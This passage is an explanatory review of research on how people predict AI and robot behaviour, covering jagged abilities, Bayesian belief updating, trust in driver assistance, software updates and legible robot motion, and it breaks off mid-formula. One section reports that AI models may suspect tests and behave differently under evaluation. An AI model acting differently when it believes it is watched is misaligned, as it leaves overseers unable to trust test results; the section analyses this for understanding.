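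Projection can also make people give up on a good system. Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions, sometimes misunderstands them, but its answers were helpful 95% of the time according to the Colloquy interview. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents some of its useless answers, taken from real conversations. Half saw mistakes a person might make, such as answering a question about which car seat to buy with advice on where to fit one. The other half saw stranger mistakes, comparable to answering that question by recommending baby food. Both kinds were equally useless, but belief in Dewey's performance fell 80% more after the strange ones. When offered a link to the chatbot or to some articles, 39% chose the chatbot after the strange mistakes and 49% after the understandable ones. Only 1.3% and 3.3% (about 6 and 15 people) went on to use it, so this last comparison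 rests on very few people.

Parents would be sensible to look for another adviser if a human one answered a question about car seats by talking about baby food. The parents applied the same rule to the system, but its strange mistakes were a poor guide to the rest of its answers.

### People may expect AI to be more even than a person

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) found that people expect an AI to have fewer weaknesses than a person, so they do not only project human patterns onto machines. In the study, 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI system. The researchers had matched the AI partners to the human ones topic by topic, so that both kinds were about equally good and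 equally uneven.

A third of the participants never saw scores. They thought the AI had answered 3.0 more questions per set than they had, and another person 0.8 more. The rest saw the real scores after each set. Their estimates improved quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that, but never became accurate. After all 16 sets, they still rated the stronger AI partners about 0.6 points higher than human partners who had done equally well.

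Participants noticed that partners were better at some topics than others. A statistical model with a separate ability for each topic fitted their estimates better than one with a single ability. But they expected an AI's abilities to be much more closely correlated than a person's. After one round with the weaker AI partners, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, even though those for mathematics and video games were already too low. A poor score in art history apparently lowered their opinion of the AI in general.

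Participants also relied less on their own performance when predicting the AI's score than when predicting another person's. When they thought they had done badly on a set, they expected another person to have done badly too, but they expected about the same score from the AI whatever their own. This seems to conflict with the mathematics experiments, where people projected human difficulty onto AI, but people may do both. They may assume that long sums are harder than short ones for AI, as they are for humans, and also that AI has a general intelligence that makes it good at every subject. The sitcom example in the survey by Vafa and colleagues seems to count against the second assumption, but people there saw a single answer, while the trivia players saw scores for whole sets.

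The study used only trivia questions, and the players were paid online workers who may not have known much about AI. People who have since spent years using chatbots may expect something different.

### Are newer models still uneven?

People's belief that abilities go together is partly right. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* compares models' scores on 39 tests and finds that a single number per model accounts for most of the differences. In a related Epoch AI analysis, the median correlation between scores on a test and this overall index was 0.90. A model that beats another on one test will probably beat it on the next, partly because newer models, trained with more computing power, are better at nearly everything.

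But this compares models with each other, and a user usually has to predict how one model will do on one task. A neighbour may know that this year's delivery robot is better overall than last year's and still not know which gate will stop it.

Evidence is mixed on whether the questions people find hard are also the ones recent AI models get wrong. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested models on 339 mathematics questions from the Korean university entrance exam. The exam authority publishes the share of candidates who got each question wrong, and because hundreds of thousands of people sat the exam, these figures are an unusually good measure of human difficulty. With time to reason, GPT-5.1 answered 93.2% of the questions correctly, Claude Opus 4.5 87.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 99.4%, which leaves few mistakes to predict. Across all the models tested with reasoning switched on, human error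 rates explained 18% of the variation between questions in how often models succeeded, so human difficulty gives some guidance, but not much.

Park and colleagues also found models with nearly the same overall score but nearly opposite patterns of mistakes. One would fail on the questions candidates found hard, while another would solve those and fail on easy ones. A person who knew only their scores would make the same predictions about both models, and would be right about the first far more often.

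The same model's performance can also vary with its settings. GPT-5.1 got 93.2% of the questions right when it could reason first, but only 8.8% when the researchers allowed it no time to reason. Someone who had seen it work with one setting and then used it with the other, perhaps without knowing the setting existed, would be wrong about whether it could answer most of the questions.

Models and people can differ sharply in which word puzzles they find hard. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) lists words that more than 80% of human solvers found but models almost always missed. Models missed "loll" and "illicit", which both have doubled consonants, 98.3% of the time. Models also agreed with one another about which puzzles were hard more than any of them agreed with people. *The Shared Word* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol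 solved 72.5% of the 43 Dutch word puzzles that every human judgement had got wrong. The researchers looked through these puzzles and found no single cause. Even so, models generally did better on the Dutch puzzles that more people solved.

People's and models' success rates match more closely on problems that ask for the most likely explanation of some facts. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.67 between how often people and models got each of 160 problems right. People were right 49% of the time on problems that at least three quarters of the models got wrong, and 85% of the time on problems that at least three quarters got right. So using what people find hard to predict what a machine will find hard works well for some kinds of task and poorly for others, and the user has to know which kind they are dealing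 with.

Robots can also be better at mental tasks than physical ones. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of how AI compares with human experts, says that AI has overtaken them on many well-defined mental tasks, but lists embodiment among the advantages people still have. A robot that runs on a general model may explain perfectly how to lift a latch and then fail to lift it. If Brooks is right about how people judge machines, a good explanation will make the owner overestimate the robot's physical ability.

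Asking an AI system which tasks are hard for it does not solve the problem of predicting where it will fail. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), language models rated the difficulty of graduate economics problems from 1 to 10 without solving them. They could pick out the very hardest problems, but their ratings of the rest were barely related to how often they succeeded. Adding irrelevant information hurt performance most on problems the models had rated easy.

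The loss from not knowing where a system will fail can be measured. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) compares a user who knows only the system's average performance with one who knows, before each task, how uncertain the system is about it. Suppose that the delivery robot saves its owner £1 on each of nine errands and breaks a £5 vase on the tenth. An owner who knows only the average sends it on all ten and is £4 better off, while an owner who knows which errand is the bad one sends it on the other nine and is £9 better off. The £5 difference is what the paper calls the cost of blindness, and improving the robot's average doesn't remove it if the robot still breaks a vase on some errand.

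### Predicting what an AI will choose

A machine's choices can also surprise people, even on tasks within its abilities. In January 2025, He and colleagues paid 300 people in the United States to make nine economic decisions with small sums at stake, then predict what GPT-4o would do when deciding for a human user. Participants saw the exact instructions given to the model and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of its average choice. The table gives averages for four of the problems.

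| Problem | People chose | People predicted for GPT-4o | GPT-4o chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give some of 100 tokens to a stranger | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, but the stranger gets double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Bet some of 100 tokens on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

The researchers measured how far people's predictions had moved from the human choice towards GPT-4o's, on a scale where 0 means that people expected GPT-4o to act exactly as people do and 1 means that they predicted its choice exactly. In the first problem, the average prediction was 4.4 tokens from what people chose and 17.3 from what GPT-4o chose, which gives a score of 4.4 / (4.4 + 17.3) = 0.20. Scores across all nine problems ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. The score for the bet overstates how well people predicted, because they expected GPT-4o to be bolder than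 themselves and it was far more cautious.

People also expected GPT-4o to share their own tastes, which He and colleagues call self-projection. Those who gave away more tokens predicted that GPT-4o would give more, even in a version of the problem they had not faced themselves. In a follow-up, 300 new people predicted other participants' choices instead of GPT-4o's. They projected their own tastes to a similar degree, but their average predictions were much more accurate, because a person's own choice is usually a close guess at what other people will choose.

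This kind of mistake can leave people worse off when an AI improves. Suppose that a person using a rule of thumb typically ends up 10 tokens from the best choice, and that they notice only a fifth of any difference between the AI's choices and people's. An AI that is always 60 tokens off seems to them 12 off, so they don't use it. If the developer improves it until it is 40 tokens off, it seems only 8 off. Anyone who finds it too much trouble to study each decision then hands the job over and does four times worse than with the rule of thumb. He and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The reversal between the two mathematics models has the same form, since an improvement changes when people use the system as well as what it does.

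GPT-4o had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and newer models may make choices closer to what people expect. He and colleagues think that self-projection will last longer, because people differ from one another while a model gives them all much the same answer to the same prompt. They found no sign that people with more experience of AI predicted better. An owner who tells a household robot to tidy up will probably expect it to put things where the owner would, at least until they can't find something.

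Human psychology still helps somewhat in guessing how a machine's tendencies go together. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) describes an experiment in which training a model towards one tendency also changed others. Claude Opus 5.5 forecast these side effects under various assumptions. When it assumed that they would mirror the correlations found in people, its forecasts correlated with the results at 0.32, and the best forecasts of any kind reached only about 0.35.

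### When is an uneven system predictable?

None of this shows that people dislike unevenness itself or can't learn it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool making ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool got one, three or five of them wrong, with the errors on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded.

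More errors led to lower bids, averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. The researchers had expected errors on easy diagrams to have a larger effect than errors on hard ones, as in the mathematics experiments. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Errors on easy diagrams did reduce people's general expectations of AI slightly more, so the effect may exist without changing what people will pay.

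Anthis and colleagues suggest that how predictable a system is depends on whether its pattern of failures matches what the user expected and how clearly the user can see that pattern. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else, yet it is easy to predict. In their experiment, all of the errors fell at either the easy or the hard end of the range of difficulty, and participants saw the diagrams in order, so the pattern was easy to spot. Vafa and colleagues' participants had only one answer to judge from. This may explain why the two studies' results differ, but no one has yet varied the clarity of the pattern while keeping the rest the same.

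The best evidence on what makes a pattern easy to learn comes from the feed-ranking experiment by Popowski and colleagues. They proposed that people can predict an algorithm if and only if it uses a single concept (compact) that comes readily to mind (available) and that people apply in the same way as the algorithm does (aligned). Each algorithm in this table meets two of these conditions and fails the third.

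| Condition that fails | Example |
|---|---|
| Available | ranks posts by how many first-person pronouns they contain |
| Compact | ranks some posts by good writing and others by bad writing, depending on their number of likes |
| Aligned | ranks posts by likes, after adding random noise to the counts |

People correctly predicted the algorithms that met all three conditions 85% of the time and the others 54% of the time, which is little better than guessing. The least predictable algorithm that met all three conditions scored 79.6%, compared with 61.6% for the most predictable of the others. Meeting only one or two of the conditions made no detectable difference.

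Popowski and colleagues conclude that an algorithm's internal complexity does not matter to whether people can predict it. One of the predictable algorithms used GPT-4o to rate how well each post was written, a calculation no person could follow, and one of the unpredictable ones counted commas. People could predict the first because their own idea of good writing agreed with GPT-4o's ratings. The condition that a person's concept must align with the algorithm's is close to a restatement of the result, since anyone who has found the right concept and applies it as the algorithm does will almost certainly predict it. It is more informative that the algorithm must also rely on a single, familiar concept, and that people often miss the concept even when it does. Only 61% of those who saw a predictable algorithm described a rule that closely matched it.

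The three conditions help to explain why some jagged systems are hard to predict and others are not. The rule "it can do all mathematics except single-variable calculus" is simple, and anyone who knew it could apply it, but nobody would think of it unprompted. A rule that comes to mind easily, such as "it can do anything easier than this", doesn't match what the model does. The delivery robot is easier to predict because the neighbour can see that it has no hand. The rule "it can't do anything that needs a hand" is familiar, simple and correct, and it covers the gate, the doorbell and the letterbox.

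Robots also fail for reasons that nobody can see from outside. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), a paper on driverless trains, points out that people can often predict when a machine will misread an image, because they recognize that poor light, motion blur and small, distant figures can cause errors. But machines also misread images that look perfectly clear to a person, and a bystander can't explain those mistakes by looking at the scene.

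### When a system suspects a test

People who extrapolate from observed runs assume that the system follows the same policy when no one is testing it. But a policy can respond to anything in a situation, including signs of a test. Suppose that a language model controls the delivery robot, and its maker tests it in a yard with painted lines, an engineer standing by and the same crate ten times in a row. If those signs make the robot drive more carefully, the engineer will learn only how it behaves in the yard. Another hundred runs there would make the engineer more confident without showing how the robot drives on the street.

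The neighbour had a similar problem with mud because they had never seen the robot face a long detour, but they could solve it by finding a street with one. In this case, observing the behaviour may change it. A prediction test in the yard would also miss the error, because the unseen cases would have the same signs as the observed ones.

Some AI models already say they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic said in November 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 did so more often than its other recent models, and that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. A system that suspects a test may still act as it would elsewhere, but the suspicion makes its results weaker evidence, by an amount nobody can work out from the tests alone. Records of ordinary use are less affected by this problem. A neighbour who has watched a robot make a dozen real deliveries may know something about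 it that its maker's tests can't show.

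## How do expectations change with experience?

Before a delivery robot arrives on their street, a resident guesses that it will bring parcels to the right door about 70% of the time. They then watch ten deliveries, and only four succeed. A sensible new estimate lies between 40% and 70%, and is closer to 70% the more firmly they held their first belief.

### The Bayesian benchmark

Bayes' rule gives an exact answer once the firmness of the first belief has a number. The usual method treats the belief as though it came from earlier trials that the person only imagined, much as Soh and colleagues gave their model of trust imaginary past observations. Suppose the neighbour's guess is worth 7 successes in 10 imaginary deliveries. The new belief adds the real deliveries to the imaginary ones:

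expected success rate = (7 + 4) / (10 + 10) = 0.55

A firmer guess, worth 70 successes in 100, would fall only to 74 / 110 = 0.67.

The neighbour can reach the same result one delivery at a time. After each delivery the belief changes by

change = (outcome − current belief) / (imaginary trials + real trials so far)

where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the first delivery fails, the change is (0 − 0.70) / (10 + 1) = −0.064, and the belief falls to 0.636. The steps shrink as the deliveries add up, and their order doesn't matter. Four successes followed by six failures lead to 0.55, and so do six failures followed by four successes.

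Now suppose a passer-by starts with the same guess but changes their belief by only half as much at each step. Their belief ends halfway between 0.70 and 0.55, at about 0.63. A person who followed Bayes' rule exactly would end in the same place if they started with a firmer guess, worth 21 successes in 30, because (21 + 4) / (30 + 10) = 0.625. So a researcher who knows only where people started and finished can't tell slow learning from a firm first belief.

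### People move about half as far

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured how firmly people held their first beliefs about an AI's accuracy. Their 240 American participants used a simulated AI assistant for three tasks of ten rounds each. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time when it checked sentences for grammar, 60% when it planned a day trip and 90% when it answered questions about pictures. In each round, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

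Before each task, the researchers asked participants how likely the AI was to be right, and what their estimate would be if its next answer were correct or incorrect. A smaller gap between the last two estimates means a firmer belief. Someone whose belief is equivalent to having seen 7 successes in 10 trials should say 73% after a correct answer (8/11) and 64% after an incorrect one (7/11), a gap of 9 points. A gap of 20 points implies a belief equivalent to only about four trials.

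Participants revised their expectations in the right direction, but only 0.52 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribed. The benchmark used each person's own answers, so participants changed their minds about half as much as those answers implied they should. Psychologists have known about this tendency since the 1960s and call it conservatism. Biswas and colleagues suggest that people take in only part of the evidence.

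The figure of one half depends on those hypothetical questions. Many participants gave inconsistent answers, and the strictest rule for excluding them left 3,430 updates. Looser rules kept up to 6,560 and gave similar results, between 0.47 and 0.49. But if people exaggerate how much a single answer would sway them, the benchmark will be too high, and ordinary learning will look slow. The experiment also stopped after ten rounds of each task, so it can't show whether people would have caught up later.

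### Impressions carry over to the next task

Participants' beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. Someone who finished a task with a belief 10 points higher than another participant's started the next task about 3 points higher, or about 4 in a simpler analysis that adjusted less for differences between people. The assistant's actual record on the earlier task had no further effect once the analysis included people's beliefs about it, so those who misjudged the assistant in one task brought part of that mistake into the next.

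Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between tasks as irrational, since they scripted the AI so that its accuracy in one task had no bearing on its accuracy in another. But participants didn't know that. For someone who has no idea how good an assistant is, its performance at grammar is some evidence about its performance at planning. How much to carry over depends on how closely the abilities are related, which is hard to judge when a system's abilities are uneven.

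Participants' starting estimates also varied with their general attitudes. Estimates were about 8 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of willingness to trust automation. Participants who knew more about AI were slightly more optimistic too.

### Why do people give up after a few errors?

According to Biswas and colleagues, a few visible errors can reduce trust in an algorithm by more than Bayes' rule would suggest, so that people rely on it less even when it does better than the alternative. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this algorithm aversion in a 2015 paper. If people learned too slowly, we would expect them to forgive a system's early mistakes instead.

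Both findings can hold, partly because a small change in belief can cause a large change in use. Suppose the passer-by thinks they would deliver a parcel to the right door 65% of the time. They let the robot carry it if they believe it succeeds 70% of the time, but not if they believe it succeeds 63% of the time. A seven-point drop in their belief takes them from always using the robot to never using it. This can't be the whole explanation, since the participants in the 2026 experiment didn't switch so abruptly. Having 10 more points of confidence in the AI raised the odds that they would let it answer by about a fifth, and 10 more points of confidence in themselves lowered the odds by about a seventh.

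People may also hold beliefs that a single error can overturn. An owner might be 90% sure that a robot is flawless and otherwise expect it to be faulty and succeed half the time, which gives an overall expected success rate of 95%. One failure shows that the robot isn't flawless, so the estimate drops to 50%. If a second owner's 95% estimate were instead based on the equivalent of 9.5 successes in 10 imaginary trials, one failure would lower it only to 86%. Both owners follow Bayes' rule, and what looks like an overreaction in the first may come from expecting machines either to work or to be broken.

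The average of one half may also hide a difference between successes and failures, which it pools. Vafa and colleagues' survey suggested that errors change people's beliefs more often than correct answers do. People could therefore react strongly to errors and barely at all to successes, and still change their expectations about half as much as they should on average.

Finally, a person who stops using a system also stops learning about it. Participants in the 2026 experiment saw the AI's answer in every round, even when they had answered themselves, but an owner who leaves the robot in the garage doesn't see what it would have done. Further use will tend to correct expectations that are too high, but expectations that are too low can last as long as the robot goes unused.

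### Advice that contradicts a firm belief

People don't revise every belief at the same rate. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (a DGP is the process that generates the data), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied how people use an AI's advice. They showed each of 377 Americans up to 160 photographs of faces. For each photograph, participants estimated the chance that the person was over 21, saw an AI's verdict ("More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21"), and could then revise their estimate.

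Under Bayes' rule, people should change their estimates most when they are unsure. If an AI is right 80% of the time and says "over 21", someone at 50% should move to 80%, while someone at 5% should move to only 17%. The participants instead moved most when the AI contradicted an estimate near 0% or 100%, less when they had been unsure, and hardly at all when it agreed with a confident estimate. This held whether or not they had learned how accurate the AI was.

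A simple rule fits this behaviour better than a variant of Bayes' rule. Under this rule, people take the verdict "over 21" to mean at least 50%, and move their estimate part of the way to the nearest value that agrees with it. If they move a fifth of the way, someone at 10% goes to 18%, someone at 40% goes to 42%, and someone at 70% stays at 70%.

Kovach and colleagues measured beliefs about the photographs, so their experiment doesn't show how people learn whether an AI is reliable. A neighbour faces a problem like the one in the experiment when judging whether a gate is locked from a robot's report, but deciding whether to believe the robot's reports at all is a different problem. The experiment does show that confident people can revise their beliefs. A participant who was nearly certain about a face changed their belief more after a contradiction than one who was unsure.

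### Learning how a robot moves

Learning how a robot moves is harder than counting its successes, because a robot arm can reach for the same bottle along countless paths. In *Familiarization to Robot Motion* (2014), Dragan and Srinivasa tested how much people learn about those paths by watching.

Twenty-five people watched videos of HERB, a robot whose two arms each have seven joints, like a human arm, reaching for a bottle in 13 places on a table. Before and after watching these videos, they looked at a picture of the robot about to reach, imagined how it would move, and then picked which of three videos matched what they had expected. One of the three showed the robot's real movement, but participants never learned which one.

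HERB's movements in this first experiment were short and efficient. For a second experiment with 24 other people, Dragan and Srinivasa made the robot's movements less natural by programming it to use its shoulder more and its wrist less, the reverse of what people do when they reach.

| Movement | Picked the real one before watching | Picked the real one after watching |
|---|---|---|
| More natural | 62% | 77% |
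| Less natural | 34% | 48% |

Watching the robot improved predictions by about the same amount in both experiments, 15 and 14 percentage points, but the unnatural movement remained much less predictable because people had started from a lower level. Many still expected the robot to move its arm in the more natural way. When the choices included the natural movement, 48% of participants picked it after watching, while 43% picked the movement the robot had actually been demonstrating, up from 29% before watching. Guessing among three videos would give 33%.

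Dragan and Srinivasa showed other groups 21 or 29 of the unnatural reaches, but these groups were no more accurate than people who had seen 13. Accuracy was lower with 29, mainly for bottle positions that people had already seen. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that these participants may have replaced their memories of particular reaches with a less accurate general idea, though they add that the drop could be due to chance or to something confusing in the extra examples. Under the Bayesian benchmark, more evidence should bring a person's belief closer to the truth, but only if the truth is among the possibilities they are considering. Someone who never thinks of an arm that avoids using its wrist won't find the rule, however many reaches they watch.

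People also learned less about new situations than they thought. In the first experiment, their accuracy reached 84% for bottle positions shown in the videos, but didn't improve for two positions at the edge of the table that the videos hadn't shown. Yet they rated their confidence in predicting the robot at 5.8 out of 7, and agreed about as strongly that the videos would help them predict it in new situations. Each person judged only two of the unseen positions, so a small improvement might have gone unnoticed. But the experiment otherwise favoured learning, because it used a single task and evenly spaced examples, and people were told to study them.

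In a last experiment, 16 people stood as close to the real robot as they could while still feeling sure that its arm wouldn't hit them. After watching the videos, they stood about 19 centimetres closer, which made their average distance almost exactly the safe one. But half of them stood too close: five of the eight who had seen the natural movement and three of the eight who had seen the unnatural one. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that a less predictable robot may sometimes be safer, because people keep away from it. With only 16 people, this is weak evidence, and some of them may have had trouble translating distances in a video into distances in a room.

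### Warnings that experience never confirms

People can also learn about a system's limits by reading or hearing about them. Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, studied how well such knowledge lasts as people use the system. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a chosen speed and slows it to maintain a distance from the car in front. Its sensors can't handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to step in.

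The researchers divided 51 people into three matched groups and gave each a different description of the same system. The first description was correct, the second left out the problems that drivers would meet, and the third added problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 kilometres of motorway in a simulator three times within six weeks.

Beggiato's doctoral dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, describes what happened in an experiment of this design. With practice, all three groups came to hold much the same picture of the system as the group with the correct description. Their trust developed differently:

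| Description | Trust over the three drives |
|---|---|
| Correct | rose steadily |
| Problems left out | fell steadily and did not recover |
| Extra problems added | started lower, then rose steadily |

Drivers who knew about a problem in advance didn't lose trust when they met it. The extra warnings lowered trust somewhat at first but not in the long run. Drivers who weren't told about problems trusted the system a little more at the beginning, but they lost that extra trust once it failed without warning.

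The drivers also did a visual task unrelated to driving, and the researchers used their pace on it to judge how alert they were to trouble. Those with the correct description slowed down on the task when a situation arose that the system might not handle. Those who hadn't heard about the problems slowed down only after running into them once. Experience corrected their expectations, but they had to meet each problem unprepared first, which is much riskier on a real road than in a simulator.

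Problems that drivers had heard about but never met tended to fade from their mental model of the system. In the simulator this was partly a correction, because the added problems didn't exist. *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, by Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, found the same effect on real roads. Fifteen drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control read the owner's manual, then drove the same route ten times over two months. The limits that faded came from the manual, so they were presumably real. The drivers' trust and skill grew quickly at first and levelled off after the fifth drive, about 185 kilometres or three and a half hours on the road. Their view of the system became stable even though the route hadn't tested all of it.

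Bayes' rule doesn't justify this fading. If the manual warns that the system may miss a motorcycle, a driver who follows ten motorcycles and sees the system detect all of them has good reason to worry less. A driver who meets no motorcycle in 185 kilometres has no new evidence and should worry as much as before. Drivers who forget the warning don't distinguish a problem that didn't happen from one that had no chance to happen. The dissertation recommends reminding drivers of such limits from time to time, for example on the car's display.

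Trust and understanding don't always change together. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, a 2015 study of 26 people, including regular users of the system, found that participants' mental models became more accurate after the system failed, but their trust stayed the same. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the falling trust of the drivers who got the incomplete description, because regular users may have expected occasional failures. The result is another reason not to use trust ratings to measure how well someone understands a system.

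### When the robot changes

The benchmark assumes that the robot stays the same while the person learns about it, but engineers update robots' software. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that an update can make an AI more accurate and still make the team of person and AI worse, because the new version fails in cases where the person has learned to rely on the old one.

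Suppose a shopkeeper sends out 100 parcels a month, half along narrow lanes and half up steep ramps. The delivery robot never fails in the lanes but often fails on the ramps. The shopkeeper learns this, sends the robot down the lanes and carries the 50 ramp parcels by hand, delivering 45 of them. Then the maker offers one of two updates.

| Version | Robot's successes in the lanes | Robot's successes on the ramps | Robot's total if it did everything | Robot does lanes, shopkeeper does ramps |
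|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 70 | 95 |
| Update A | 45 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 80 | 90 |
| Update B | 50 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 77 | 95 |

Update A improves the robot's performance by 10 parcels in 100 but worsens the team's by five. The shopkeeper doesn't benefit from the improvement on the ramps, because the robot never goes there, and loses out from the new failures in the lanes, where nobody checks any more. Update B improves the robot less but does no harm, because it introduces no new failures.

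Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible if it fits what users have already learned. One measure of compatibility is the share of the old version's successes that the new version also gets right. Update A keeps at most 65 of the old robot's 70 successes, or 93%, while Update B can keep all of them. Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary machine-learning methods didn't produce compatible updates on three tasks where mistakes have serious consequences. They proposed a training method that penalises new errors more than old ones, which lets developers choose how much accuracy to give up for compatibility.

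The shopkeeper could also learn how the new version behaves, but a long record with the old version makes this slow. Suppose the old robot succeeded on all 50 lane deliveries, and nine of the next ten succeed after Update A. If the shopkeeper treats all 60 deliveries as one record, they will expect a success rate of 59/60, or 98%, although the true rate is now 90%. If they count the old record as only 10 successes because the robot has changed, they will expect 19/20, or 95%.

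If a robot never changes, old observations are as informative as new ones, so reacting strongly to the last few deliveries is a mistake. That reaction may be sensible when the robot does change, because an update can make some of the old record obsolete. People have to guess how much, which is much harder if nobody announces the update or says what it affects.

### Teaching a robot that is learning

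People who teach a robot expect it to change, but they can't see its software, so they judge whether it has changed by how it acts. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots and compared when each robot actually learned with when it appeared to.

In some of the studies the robot wasn't learning. It followed a script, but its gaze and responses made it look attentive, and teachers adjusted to it as they might to a child. They changed their demonstrations, exaggerated their movements and altered their timing, though none of this affected what the robot would do later. In another study, the robot moved to a new position between demonstrations but learned only after the session had ended. Its teachers thought it more important to show varied examples than teachers of a robot that stayed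 still did. In that case the false impression was useful, because varied examples help a robot learn.

People may think a robot has learned nothing from their corrections when it has learned a little from each one, but not enough to change its behaviour noticeably. In three of the studies that Dallas and colleagues reviewed, the robot kept learning while it worked, and people gave it feedback only at certain moments or in limited amounts. The reviewers conclude from these studies that the timing of feedback matters more than the amount, but they call their review preliminary, and they chose the studies from a single reference list.

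Even when a change is visible, it may be due to luck. Suppose the delivery robot succeeds four times in ten, its owner corrects it, and it then succeeds six times in ten. The owner will probably credit the correction, but a robot that still had a 40% success rate would have about a one-in-six chance of succeeding at least six times in ten.

Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, tried telling teachers directly when the robot had learned something they hadn't meant to teach. In their study, 150 people taught a virtual robot a puzzle like sudoku, in which no colour, shape or size may appear twice in a row or column. In each of 25 rounds, the teacher showed the robot three tokens and typed what the lesson was meant to be. The robot saw only the tokens, so if all three had different colours, for example, it learned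 the colour rule, whatever the teacher had typed.

A language model compared the teacher's typed intention with what the robot had learned, and the program turned the result into a mismatch score from 0 to 1. By the paper's formula, the score is the share of learned concepts that the teacher didn't intend. A teacher who wants to show large tokens but picks three small ones gets a score of 1. If a teacher means to teach colours and shapes but the robot learns only colours, the formula gives 0, while the paper's example gives 0.5. That example seems to use the share of intended concepts that the robot didn't learn.

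The 50 teachers who received feedback based on this score taught the robot an average of 10.5 of the 13 possible concepts. Another 50, who were told only whether the robot had learned anything, taught 9.5, and the last 50, who received no feedback, taught 8.9. The advantage over no feedback is fairly clear, but the advantage over simple feedback is barely significant on a one-sided test.

Richter and colleagues conclude that the mismatch feedback improved people's understanding of how the robot learned, but the teachers didn't think so. Teachers who received the feedback rated the correctness of their mental model of the robot's learning at 2.1 out of 5 on average, and the other two groups gave 2.2 and 2.3. All three groups were very frustrated. The feedback may have steered teachers away from lessons that didn't work without showing them why, or the teachers may have understood more than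 they realised. Richter and colleagues could have tested which was true by showing the teachers new sets of tokens and asking what the robot would learn from each.

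## How does surprise disrupt people who work beside a robot?

People who work beside a robot plan their next move around what they expect it to do, and they often have to start before they can tell whether they were right. A wrong guess therefore matters more to them than to someone watching a delivery robot from a window, who loses nothing by misjudging its route.

### What a wrong prediction costs

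Suppose a shopkeeper packs parcels at a bench while a robot arm fetches large and small boxes, which need different padding. The shopkeeper sees the arm set off, expects a large box and starts gathering the large padding, but the arm picks up a small box. The shopkeeper now has to notice the mistake, stop, work out what to do instead, and put the padding back without getting in the arm's way. Suppose this takes six seconds, while a correct guess would have saved three seconds compared with waiting to see which box the arm took.

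If the shopkeeper guesses correctly with probability *p*, starting early saves on average

3*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 9*p* − 6 seconds

per box. This is positive only if *p* is above two thirds. A shopkeeper who is 90% sure gains 2.1 seconds per box by starting early. One who is only 60% sure would lose 0.6 seconds, and does better to wait.

People can therefore lose more time after a surprise than during it. Suppose the surprise lowers the shopkeeper's confidence from 90% to 60%, although their guesses would still be right 90% of the time. They now wait and watch, and lose 2.1 seconds on every box. After 20 boxes they have lost 42 seconds, seven times as long as the original mistake delayed them. Their confidence can recover because they still see what the arm does while they wait, but this may be slow if they revise their beliefs only about half as far as they should, as Biswas and colleagues'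 participants did. If their guesses really are right only 60% of the time, waiting is sensible and they have learned something from the surprise.

How surprising an action is doesn't determine how much it disrupts a person's work. If both sizes of box took the same padding, the wrong box would be just as surprising but wouldn't delay the shopkeeper. The arm might also startle the shopkeeper by taking a strange path to the expected box, but the shopkeeper would already be gathering the right padding. For this kind of work, a person mainly needs to know early what the robot is reaching for.

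### Predictable motion and legible motion

Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa separated these two needs in 2013, and Dragan's doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, develops the idea. People often use "predictable" and "legible" interchangeably, but predictable motion matches what an observer who knows the goal expects, while legible motion lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it early from the movement.

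The mathematics assumes that observers expect robots to be efficient. Every path has a cost, such as its length, and an observer who knows the goal finds a path less likely the more it costs:

P(path | goal) ∝ exp(−cost of the path)

The most predictable path is therefore the cheapest one. An observer who doesn't know the goal has seen only the start of the path, and can work backwards with Bayes' rule, as in inverse planning:

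P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−(cost so far + lowest cost of finishing)) / exp(−lowest cost from the start)

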